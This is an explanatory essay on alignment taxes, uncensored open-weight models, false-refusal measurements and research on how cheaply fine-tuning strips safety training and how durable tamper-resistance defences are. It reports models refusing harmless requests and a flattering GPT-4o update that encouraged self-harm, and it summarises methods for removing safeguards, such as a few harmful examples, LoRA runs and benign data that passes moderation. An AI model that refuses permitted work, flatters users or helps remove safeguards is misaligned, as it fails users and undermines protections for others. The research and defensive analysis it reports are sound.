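# Open-weight models and uncensoring: can a costly alignment tax survive open release?

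## What is an alignment tax, and how can open weights let people avoid it?

An alignment tax is any disadvantage that comes from making an artificial intelligence (AI) system aligned, compared with an unaligned system of the same kind. Loosely speaking, an aligned system does what its users ask and avoids harming anyone else. Aligning a system takes a developer money and time, and can make the system slower, more expensive or less willing to help. This matters for safety because people tend to drop precautions that put them at a disadvantage.

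A company that keeps its model on its own servers decides for all its customers how much to give up for safety. But anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, run them and change them. Some people have used that freedom to make uncensored models, such as those Eric Hartford released in 2023. These are open-weight models that have had their refusals removed or were never trained to refuse.

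### How developers build a chat model and make it safe

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine those predictions. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the two open-weight gpt-oss models has about 117 billion parameters. They fill a file of about 65 gigabytes, and the model runs on a single data-centre graphics processor.

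Developers set these numbers in stages, starting with pretraining on an enormous body of text (trillions of word fragments for gpt-oss). This produces a base model, which only continues text and may well respond to a question with more questions. Developers then turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples. Some of this training teaches the model to follow instructions, reason and use tools, while safety training teaches it to decline harmful requests. A side effect of safety training is the false refusal, where the model declines a harmless request. All of this training adjusts the same weights, so the model's refusal behavior is already part of the weights people download.

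Run-time safeguards are separate from the model's weights and operate while the model is in use. Anthropic, which sells access to its Claude models, screens conversations with separate programs that detect and block dangerous material. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The next version runs a lightweight check on all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a check that uses more computation. This reduced the extra computation to roughly 1%, and in a month of real use the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. However, *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, notes that OpenAI uses significant computation to monitor all tool use by its Astra model in external deployment for signs of misalignment.

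### Three kinds of alignment tax

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who worked on OpenAI's early instruction-following model InstructGPT, distinguishes three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of performance caused by alignment. A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work, such as researchers' time and payments to the people who rate answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one aligned enough to release. Kokotajlo (2020) had made nearly the same distinctions in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, asking whether a safe system could match its rivals on performance, cost and how soon it could be built.

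Technical papers often use "alignment tax" for the performance tax alone. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), for instance, defines it as the model's score on a set of general tests before safety training, minus its score afterwards. A drop of two points on a test is hard to price, though, and Leike proposes a more practical unit: how much extra computing the aligned model needs, when in use, to get back to the performance of the unaligned one. Suppose the aligned model matches its rival only if it always writes two answers and keeps the better. Every request then takes twice the computing, which is a 100% tax. (Leike's other example, four answers on a tenth of all tasks, comes to 40% in the post. By the same definition it should be 30%, because the model would have written one of the four anyway.)

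This unit works for errors that another attempt may fix, but it works badly for refusals. If a model declines a request every time, resampling can't recover the answer, and the user loses the whole value of that task.

Leike estimates the other two taxes from experience. His "pretty rough" guess is that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. Most of InstructGPT's development cost did not depend on the model's size. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, but by the time Leike was writing, the team could get a fairly good result in three.

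How large an alignment tax is tolerable depends on who has to bear it. *Alignment Tax*, an encyclopedia entry on the AI safety forum LessWrong, describes two extremes. With no tax, there is no reason to deploy an unaligned system, and with a maximal tax, alignment destroys all of the system's usefulness. For the range in between, the entry credits the researcher Paul Christiano with two responses: find the will to accept the tax, or reduce it. The first requires companies and governments to be willing, and after an open release it also requires the willingness of everyone with a copy of the weights.

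### The argument that open release makes the tax optional

The argument has four steps:

1. A safety measure that makes a model more expensive or less useful gives its users a reason to do without it.
2. Published weights give them the means, because whoever holds the weights controls how the model runs and can train it further.
3. The publisher cannot recall the weights.
4. After release, therefore, only those who are willing to pay the tax go on paying it.

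Leike supports the opening premise with a commercial argument. If one of several companies with equally capable models accepts a performance tax, customers who care about the affected ability will move to a competitor. Switching is easy for customers who use a model over the internet, and Leike thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive. The post gives image generators as an example. OpenAI launched DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses, while Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and spread more widely. Leike adds that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways. The example is weak evidence for the size of the effect, but developers of safety methods reason similarly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) treats a small loss of ability and little added complexity as conditions for getting a safety technique adopted.

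It is much better established that people have the means to avoid the tax, and that a developer cannot recall weights it has released. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a company can do with a model it hosts: monitor use, limit it, investigate abuse, cut off a customer, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. The company loses these powers over every copy that someone downloads. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosted, and outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Thinking Machines Lab's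 *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) also calls release irreversible, though it defends publishing weights because this spreads control over AI and lets outsiders inspect and revise a developer's choices.

Open weights make an alignment tax optional, but many people may still accept it out of preference or inertia. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove a safeguard, and identifies highly motivated malicious actors as the concern.

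### Which costs a downloader can avoid

Open release affects Leike's three taxes differently. By the time the weights are public, the developer has already paid the development tax. Downloaders get the result for free and have no reason to undo it, since much of the money went into making the model follow instructions. They also can't avoid the months of delay while the developer holds the model back to finish alignment work, unless the developer publishes the base model earlier.

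Run-time safeguards are the easiest part of an alignment tax to avoid. Customers of a hosted service cannot switch off a filter that runs on the company's server. That filter is not part of the weights, so people who download the model run it without a filter unless they add one. Even when a publisher supplies a filter with the model, Casper and colleagues call it trivial to disable. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it warned businesses that some would need to add their own safeguards to match the protections around its hosted models.

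A tax that training has put into the weights takes more work to avoid. The downloader can fine-tune the refusals away, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, describes as quick and cheap. If the developer has also published the base model, the downloader can instead start from there and skip the safety training, but somebody then has to train the model to follow instructions. Starting from the base model also doesn't undo choices made during pretraining. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the text on which it pretrained gpt-oss, and going back to the base model would not restore that material.

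### When removal pays

A small calculation shows how these costs compare. The figures are illustrative. Let S be what a user would spend on computing in a year if the model carried no tax, t the tax rate, and R the one-off cost of removing the safeguard. With the safeguard the user pays (1 + t)S, so removal saves tS a year. It pays for itself within the year when

tS > R,

that is, when the tax rate is higher than R/S.

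Take R = $200, a plausible figure given that researchers have stripped the safety training from a large open-weight model for less. The break-even tax then falls as spending rises:

| Yearly computing without the tax (S) | Break-even tax rate (R/S) |
|---|---|
| $200 | 100% |
| $2,000 | 10% |
| $20,000 | 1% |

For someone who spends $200 a year, removing the safeguard would save money only if the tax were as heavy as the one in Leike's two-answer example. For a business that spends $20,000, any tax above 1% is enough. If the safeguard is a filter that the downloader never has to run, R is close to zero, and any tax at all gives a user who cares only about cost a reason to leave it off.

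Developers can try to lower t, as Anthropic did with its filters, or raise R. Raising R means improving what researchers call tamper resistance, which is how much effort it takes someone with the weights to undo a safeguard. This is harder than the formula suggests, because once one person has removed the safeguards, others can download the modified model with little effort beyond finding it. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

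The formula also leaves out some costs of removing a safeguard. Removal can damage the model, and the lost quality should be counted alongside R, as should the hours of skilled work and any legal risk. Some users want the safeguard for themselves. A school that gives pupils a chatbot, for example, would have to rebuild whatever it removed. The formula can understate the benefit of removal too. A user with a tiny computing bill may still remove refusals because the model will not do one particular job, and tS does not include the value of that job.

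### Serving the user and protecting others

So far "alignment" has covered two different things, and users feel very differently about them. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues define an aligned AI as helpful, honest and harmless. They acknowledge that these aims will conflict when a user asks for help with something that would hurt someone else. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, lists faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization as separate values.

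Users want the part of alignment that serves them. Leike reports that people on average preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 base model. By that measure, the performance tax was negative, because alignment made the model more useful. *The case for a negative alignment tax* builds on results like this one. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is fine-tuning that rewards the kinds of answer people prefer. Researchers developed it with safety in mind, and the leading companies all adopted it because their products were worse without it.

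A reader replied that this mixes two effects. The reader argued that if the people rating answers had rewarded only helpfulness and ignored harm, the model would have lost no ability, and users who complain about refusals would have liked it better. The reply seems right about refusals, and Leike concedes that the InstructGPT comparison leaves out content restrictions, which may carry their own tax. Uncensoring tries to remove a chat model's refusals while keeping its ability to follow instructions, and it succeeds only to the extent that removing them doesn't damage that ability.

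In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, Christiano uses "alignment" to mean the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designer wants, so he would not call the refusals alignment. By this definition, developers can make different choices about whether a system writes sexual content or comments on politics, and an uncensored model can be well aligned, with the person who downloads it in the designer's place. Christiano worried that companies would use alignment methods to make extremely inoffensive products and so turn people against the whole field. One commenter thought this had already begun. Stability AI had retrained its image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data without sexual images, and the new version seemed worse at depicting people. The commenter knew of someone who had bought a machine to fine-tune models because of the change.

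The distinction between serving the user and protecting others is not always clear. Askell and colleagues include taking care with sensitive or consequential advice under "harmless", and that care often protects the person asking. A user who removes every refusal to get rid of those meant to protect others loses that protection too.

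## What did supporters of uncensored models object to, and how much was safety training costing them?

By May 2023 Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft software engineer, had released several uncensored models, and people kept asking how he had made them. His blog post *Uncensored Models*, published that month, also explained why he thought such models should exist. He objected more to how open models had acquired their safety training than to the training itself.

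At the time, developers of open chat models typically fine-tuned a base model, such as Meta's LLaMA, on answers collected from ChatGPT. Some of these answers were refusals, so the new model learned what to refuse and how to word its refusals. The developers of Alpaca, Vicuna and WizardLM therefore adopted OpenAI's decisions about which requests to refuse, whether or not they agreed.

Hartford gives an example from WizardLM's training data. The user asks the model to play a spy and hide the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotations about success, using the last letter of each. The assistant declines to help with "illegal or unethical activities, including espionage". The request was a harmless word puzzle, and a useful answer would have pointed out that it was impossible, because the message has thirteen letters and the list has five quotations.

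### Hartford's four arguments

Hartford began by conceding that OpenAI's alignment was "pretty good" for general purposes, and that a popular public chatbot clearly should resist questions about making bombs or drugs. "I do not oppose alignment," he said later that year in 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*. He wanted service providers to choose the alignment of their own models, so that a Catholic charity and Planned Parenthood could each have one that suited them.

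His first argument was that ChatGPT's answers followed American popular culture and American law and had a progressive political bias, while people of other countries, religions and parties deserved models of their own. This is a good reason to let people change a model's values but a weaker one to remove refusals altogether, since few cultures want a chatbot to help with murder. Hartford left both refusals and answers he considered biased out of the training data, so his judgment of what was neutral replaced OpenAI's. Refusals are fairly easy to recognize, but one reader asked how he could identify a biased answer without substituting his own bias. The post doesn't include an answer.

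The second argument is that refusals block legitimate uses. Hartford mentions novels with evil characters, erotic role play, and curiosity about how a bomb works. The novelist has the strongest case, because a murder scene rarely needs instructions that would work. Curiosity is harder to defend as a general rule. Hartford is right that wanting to know how to build a bomb is different from building one, but the model usually can't distinguish a curious person from someone who plans to build one, and both can use a working answer.

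Third, Hartford appeals to ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He compares the AI to his toaster, car and knife, which do what he wants. This is a reasonable objection to a company that wants to control what adults do in private, but it doesn't address harm to third parties. Governments restrict how people use their own cars and knives partly to prevent such harm. Hartford says users are responsible for what they do with a model's output, but holding them responsible requires finding them, usually after the damage is done.

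404 Media's reporter ran two of Hartford's models on a local computer. One answered a question about suicide with a warning and a hotline number, but described methods when the reporter insisted. The other offered suggestions for rounding up a minority for deportation. The first kind of answer endangers the owner of the computer, and the second concerns other people, who never agreed to anything. (The reporter's tests show what the models were willing to write. They don't show that anybody could do more harm with it than with a search engine.)

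The last argument is for what Hartford calls composable alignment. Developers would first make a model that follows instructions and refuses nothing, and whoever runs a service would then add the restrictions it needs. Interconnects' *Open-source LLMs' harmlessness gap*, a newsletter post from mid-2023, gives this some support, since it describes how Anthropic's published method also trained a helpful model first and made it harmless afterwards. But open developers had only reached the first step, and the post expresses doubt that releasing the result was in the spirit of Anthropic's work. Hartford's plan also relies on a service provider to add the restrictions, and someone who runs the model at home has no provider. He overstates the need for an unaligned starting point too, since a downloader can retrain a model that already refuses.

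### What "lobotomized" meant

Many users put the complaint more crudely, saying that safety training had "lobotomized" their chatbots. The word implied both that the models refused too much and that they had become less capable. One reader made both complaints in a comment under the Interconnects post, writing that GPT-4 had got worse since its release and that Anthropic's Claude had too. The reader said Claude could no longer count correctly and would not discuss some concepts, and concluded that quality goes down as alignment goes up.

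The comment shows what annoyed people, but even if Claude did get worse at counting, safety training may not have been the cause. Companies change hosted models for many reasons, including to save computing power, and customers don't see what changed.

Llama 2-Chat, which Meta released in July 2023, was easier to examine because anyone could run the same version repeatedly. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that it would not explain how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, or say where Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had his office. In another setting it declined to help a user beat their partner at checkers, because discussing such strategies was "not appropriate or ethical".

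### How often models refuse harmless requests

XSTest contains 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), while others ask for a definition or mention violence in a game. Röttger and colleagues read all the answers themselves and counted full refusals separately from partial ones, such as an answer that begins with an objection but still provides help.

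| Model | Full refusals | Partial refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts. Deleting Llama 2-Chat's system prompt cut its full refusals from 38% to 14% without changing its weights. Meta withdrew the prompt after this and other criticism. More than half of the full refusals therefore came from text that anyone running the model could remove. The remaining 14% came from the model as trained. Röttger and colleagues think these models had become too sensitive to particular words.

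A model can avoid refusing safe questions by refusing nothing, but then it also answers very dangerous ones, as Mistral's model did without a system prompt. GPT-4 refused all but one of the test's 200 unsafe requests and still answered over 90% of the safe ones in full. So a developer could avoid most false refusals while keeping the justified ones, at least on questions of this kind.

Meta's own figures seem to contradict XSTest. On ordinary requests, Meta found that its model falsely refused only about 0.05%, even after training on all the available safety data. The rate was much higher on 210 prompts that Meta had chosen because they sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", which is a sweet. The two results are compatible, because how many refusals a user meets depends on what they ask. Suppose that one request in twenty resembles an XSTest question. Using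 Meta's rate for the other nineteen, the user would meet a full refusal about

0.95 × 0.05% + 0.05 × 38% ≈ 2%

of the time. For a crime writer whose every request mentions killing, the rate could be close to 38%. This is only a rough illustration, since the two figures come from different set-ups, but it suggests why Meta could regard false refusals as rare while some of its users found the model useless.

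Safety training made some models much less useful for technical work. In computer security, attackers and defenders often make requests that look the same. *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) tested models on borderline but harmless security questions. Code Llama 70B, Meta's programming model, refused 70% of them, while several other models refused fewer than 15%.

Current models now rarely fail the original test. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports that six hosted models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the safe XSTest questions when tested in August 2026. Some of the improvement may come from developers training models to pass a well-known test. The same models refused 15–45% of requests from FalseReject, a newer and deliberately harder set of 1,187 requests labelled harmless.

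False refusals have not declined in every family of open-weight models. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) asked models to answer as people from various social groups. Newer Llama and Qwen models falsely refused less often than their predecessors, but Google's Gemma 2 did so more often than the first Gemma. One Gemma 2 model falsely refused 13% of the time on one task.

Models still differ widely in how often they refuse biology tasks. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested 19 models on 47 protein-design tasks that involved only human proteins and carried no biosecurity warning. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 76.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 57.9%. The version before Opus 4.7 had refused 33.3%. Thirteen of the models refused 6% or less, including the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, which refused nothing. For biologists, the complaint of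 2023 is still accurate about some leading models.

Not all of these refusals come from safety training, and only the model's own refusals would carry over to published weights. Weidener and colleagues found that Anthropic's refusals were so uniform that a filter outside the model may have produced many of them. Jordan counted the two kinds separately for Anthropic's newer Opus 5. Across all the benchmark prompts, including the harmful ones, a filter stopped 794 requests and the model itself refused 790.

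### Whether safety training makes models less able

Some early evidence supports the second claim. While OpenAI was training the first InstructGPT, scores fell on some standard question-answering and translation tests. According to *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the team recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning. The post also reports that alignment training sometimes raises scores on several tests. But InstructGPT's training mainly taught it to follow instructions, so we can't infer much from either result about the effects of training a model to refuse requests.

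Meta ran a more direct experiment with Llama 2. It kept about 900,000 examples of helpful behavior fixed and raised the amount of safety data in steps, from none to about 100,000 examples. The average helpfulness score stayed the same. That score came from Meta's own scoring model, so it calls for some caution, but a large loss of ability would probably have been visible. False refusals did rise with the amount of safety data, so users were right about them in this case, but they were probably wrong that safety training had made the model much less capable.

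Safety training had a different effect on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models that already reasoned well on 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses. One version of the data paired each request with a short, fixed thought and a flat refusal, while the other, called SafeChain, contained long reasoning about the request. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) instead used reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own responses and training reinforces those that score well for safety. The newest study, *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), trained models on safety and reasoning problems together. All scores below are percentages of correct answers.

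| Study | Model and safety training | Reasoning or general test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B, flat refusals | Average of three | 63.4 | 32.5 |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B, SafeChain | Average of three | 63.4 | 56.3 |
| Huang and colleagues | DeepSeek 32B, SafeChain | Graduate-level science | 55.6 | 54.6 |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek 7B, joint training | Average of five | 65.5 | 64.8 |
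| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek 14B, joint training | Average of five | 73.4 | 73.8 |
| Jia and colleagues | DeepSeek 7B, reinforcement learning | Competition mathematics | 46.3 | 49.5 |

Safety training on flat refusals lowered the s1.1 model's score below the 40.8 of the ordinary chat model it was built from, so a short course of training erased all it had gained from learning to reason. Harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%. SafeChain reduced the model's ability much less but left harmful answers at 30.8%.

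The DeepSeek model may have lost only one point because the SafeChain examples came from a larger DeepSeek model. Huang and colleagues suspect that training does less damage when the examples resemble what the model would have written anyway. But this training also did less to reduce harmful answers, which fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

Jia and colleagues found a negative tax, meaning that the same training raised both the safety scores and the mathematics score. The gain in mathematics was small, on a test with only 30 problems, and their second model gained in mathematics but lost about a point in graduate-level science. They tested no models larger than 8 billion parameters. Still, reinforcement learning avoided the losses that several kinds of ordinary fine-tuning caused in the same experiments.

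Sun and colleagues try to prevent the loss directly. At each step of training they calculate two adjustments to the weights, one that would improve safety (*s*) and one that would improve reasoning (*r*). If the two conflict, which means that their dot product *s·r* is negative, they remove the conflicting part of the safety adjustment:

*s′* = *s* − (*s·r* / ‖*r*‖²) *r*

Suppose that *r* = (1, 0) and *s* = (−1, 2). The safety adjustment would move the first weight in the wrong direction for reasoning, so the corrected version, (0, 2), leaves that weight alone and keeps the change to the second. For small enough steps, safety training then cannot reduce performance on the reasoning problems used in training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a blunter method from earlier work, which freezes the weights that matter most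 for reasoning.

Sun and colleagues write that their method effectively eliminates the safety tax, but they define that tax as lost reasoning performance. This definition leaves out false refusals, such as when a model turns down a novelist or a security engineer because the request contains an alarming word. In their own results, averaged over three tests, safety training raised the 7B model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 4.7% to 22.3%. Without extra training on harmless requests that merely look dangerous, the rate rose to 47.7%.

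Developers can reduce false refusals separately. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) varied how the refusals in the training data were written, to reduce false ones, and found negligible differences on six standard tests of general ability. Someone who strips the refusals out of a well-trained model should therefore expect answers to the questions it used to decline, but little improvement in mathematics or coding.

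## How easily is safety training removed, and can it be made to last?

In October 2023, five months after Hartford's post, two groups of researchers published measurements of how little it takes to undo safety training. Later work on making safeguards last starts from their results, although the experiments are now three years old and used models that are not advanced by today's standards.

### Ten examples, or an ordinary training set

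In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smallest Llama 2-Chat. They tested each model with 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the companies' policies prohibited. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, where 5 was the most harmful. The table gives the share of answers rated 5 before and after fine-tuning.

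| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca, everyday instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, everyday instructions | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

(The starting figures vary because each set of data came with its own system prompt.)

Fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to undo most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training, and it cost less than $0.20. Developers use thousands or even millions of examples for that safety training. The test instructions did not overlap with the fine-tuning examples, so the models had become willing to answer harmful requests in general, rather than just memorizing a few forbidden answers.

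The Alpaca and Dolly results matter even to people who don't want to remove safety training. Both datasets are ordinary collections of instructions and helpful answers, yet training on them made the models several times more likely to give the worst kind of answer. Qi and colleagues imagine a school that fine-tunes a chatbot for its pupils and trusts the original safety training to survive. Mixing safety examples into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of such answers from 31.8% to about 20%, still well above its rate before fine-tuning.

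GPT-3.5 Turbo was also a closed model. Customers sent their examples to OpenAI, which did the fine-tuning and kept the weights. A company that sells such a service therefore faces much the same risk of having its safety training removed as a company that publishes weights. Screening customers' data only partly solves the problem. Another set of ten examples contained nothing harmful, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them, but fine-tuning on them still raised the rate to 87.3%. Unlike a publisher of open weights, however, the company can test the fine-tuned model before the customer uses it and withdraw it later if necessary.

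### Under $200 for the largest Llama 2 model

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, used LoRA, an inexpensive kind of fine-tuning, on a model ten times the size. They spent less than $200, the source of the removal cost in the earlier break-even example. The original model refused 744 of their 783 harmful requests, and the modified one refused 5. It also answered most of a separate set of 103 requests about copyright, which the fine-tuning had not covered. The researchers did not release the modified model, the training data or the exact method.

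They also checked whether the model had become less capable. Its score went from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, which tests common sense by asking for the most likely continuation of a passage.

Removing the safety training therefore caused no loss of ability that these tests could detect. The scores also suggest that the training had barely reduced the model's abilities, so its performance tax consisted almost entirely of refusals. If the training had been suppressing knowledge or common sense, removing it should have brought some back, but the gain was only one point. Similarly, in Meta's own experiment, adding safety data left helpfulness unchanged.

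That inference doesn't necessarily follow, because fine-tuning might fail to repair an ability that safety training had damaged. Multiple-choice tests also don't measure the quality of the model's answers to harmful requests, and a model that has stopped refusing may still give instructions that don't work.

### Why removal is cheap

A model learns most of its facts and skills during pretraining. Safety training uses far less data and mainly changes how the model responds to certain requests. The knowledge behind a harmful answer stays in the weights, so someone removing the refusals doesn't have to teach the model anything. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training makes only "relatively surface-level changes".

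*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) describes how safety training can mainly affect the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a model's answer. A model writes one token at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it, so an answer that begins "I cannot" will nearly always continue as a refusal. A model can therefore do well in safety tests because training has made such openings very likely, even if training has changed little about how it would continue from any other opening.

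Researchers can see this by comparing the safety-trained model with its base model at each position in the answer. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ *P*(*x*) ln( *P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*) ),

where *P*(*x*) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to the next token *x*, and *Q*(*x*) is the base model's probability. Suppose that, for some harmful request, the base model opens with a refusal 10% of the time and the safety-trained model 99% of the time. If we treat all other openings as one alternative,

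D = 0.99 ln(0.99/0.10) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.90) ≈ 2.2.

The divergence D is zero at a later position where both models give the same probabilities. In the chat models of 2024, it was concentrated in the first few tokens.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training can work by changing just the opening of a response because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) adds to a base model only the part of alignment that a change to its last layer can capture, which affects the choice of words but not the earlier processing. This reproduced a large part of alignment, especially on safety and toxicity, though not all of it.

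Developers can make the change from safety training less shallow. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before it answers, which spreads the difference from the untrained model over the whole assessment. This should help against users who manipulate the opening words of the response. But someone with the weights can presumably retrain the assessment too.

### Training a model to resist tampering

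Some defences add resistance after pretraining. Circuit breaking, for example, trains a model so that harmful requests scramble its internal activity while harmless ones leave it as it was. Other methods simulate an attack during training. In outline, the developer looks for weights *θ* that minimize

*L*(*θ*) + *λ* *H*(*A*(*θ*)),

where *L* measures errors on ordinary tasks, *A*(*θ*) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and *H* measures how harmful the attacked model is. A larger *λ* puts more emphasis on resistance and less on usefulness, so the tax is built into the formula. The weakness is in *A*, because the model learns to withstand the attacks that its developer simulated, and a real attacker can choose a different one.

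Researchers usually measure resistance in fine-tuning steps, each of which is one adjustment of the weights. According to Casper and colleagues, attackers can undo ordinary safety training and unlearning (training a model to lose particular knowledge) within dozens of steps. Papers that propose stronger defences often report that these defences withstand thousands of hostile examples or more, but when other researchers test them, the best last only several hundred steps. Defences that survive repeated fine-tuning tend to considerably reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

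Results are hard to compare, since a defence can stop one attack and fail against another. *TamperBench* (2026) runs the same set of attacks on 21 open-weight models, including five versions of one Llama model with added defences, and measures lost usefulness as well as harmful answers. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) still described tamper resistance as a central open problem, because existing safeguards typically fail against some of the changes a downloader can make.

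Several hundred steps of fine-tuning is also a smaller obstacle than it sounds, because anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can run a few thousand for little extra money.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If the problem is that dangerous knowledge stays in the weights, a developer can try to keep it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the full data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A milder filter used a small classifier to keep some of the harmless documents that the list had flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

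The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense, but much worse on questions about hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of scientific papers on that subject. The filtered models withstood this for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times as long as models with defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text restored none of the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. Filtering therefore protects well against the accidents that Qi and colleagues found.

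A determined attacker can still easily afford 10,000 steps. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run takes about ten hours on a data-centre processor and costs around $50. That is less than Lermen and colleagues spent in 2023 to remove ordinary safety training, although their model was ten times larger and their budget also paid for the training data. Training a model with ten times the parameters on the same amount of text would cost roughly $500.

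Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own test on models that learn by predicting hidden amino acids in protein sequences. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but hardly affected other tasks. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all the lost performance. Recovery cost more for larger models, but at most about $80 for the largest, which had 3 billion parameters.

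These estimates assume that the attacker already has suitable data, which may be the more expensive part. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing research dataset that, together with its test questions, had cost over $200,000 to make. A dataset of truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble because that takes expertise. But one person could assemble it and share it with others, just as one person can share a model without refusals.

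Filtering also has limits that more computing power doesn't change. A model that never learned a subject can still use a document about it supplied with the question. Adding circuit breaking prevented this in O'Brien and colleagues' tests, but no combination of defences survived when they fine-tuned a model and also supplied the documents. Filtering also does little to preserve refusals, because a model needs specific facts to help with advanced biology but hardly any to write abuse or agree to a harmful request. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to manipulate than models trained with it.

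Even for scientific knowledge, the results depend on how the developer filters the training data. Casper and colleagues cite work that found the filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. It's hard to find out why, because developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how they chose it.

### Does missing knowledge guarantee slow relearning?

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) challenged the reasoning behind filtering. A model may contain no information about a subject and still be able to learn it very quickly.

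They prove this with a tiny model that has one weight, *a*. Its input *x* is either +1 or −1, the correct answer is *x* itself, and the model answers *ax*. When *a* = 0, every answer is zero, so the model reveals nothing about the task. Its error is

½(*a* − 1)²,

and the slope of that error at *a* = 0 is −1. One training step of size 1 moves *a* from 0 to 1, and the model is then always right. Knowing nothing gave it no protection at all.

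Rosati and colleagues then rewrote the weights of the *Deep Ignorance* models in an equivalent form, which left each model's answers unchanged but altered how it responded to further training. After brief fine-tuning, the rewritten filtered model got 69.3% of its training questions right, compared with 68.9% for the ordinary unfiltered model and 58.5% for the filtered model as released. They could also rewrite the unfiltered model to learn more slowly than the filtered one, so the apparent advantage of filtering could disappear or even reverse.

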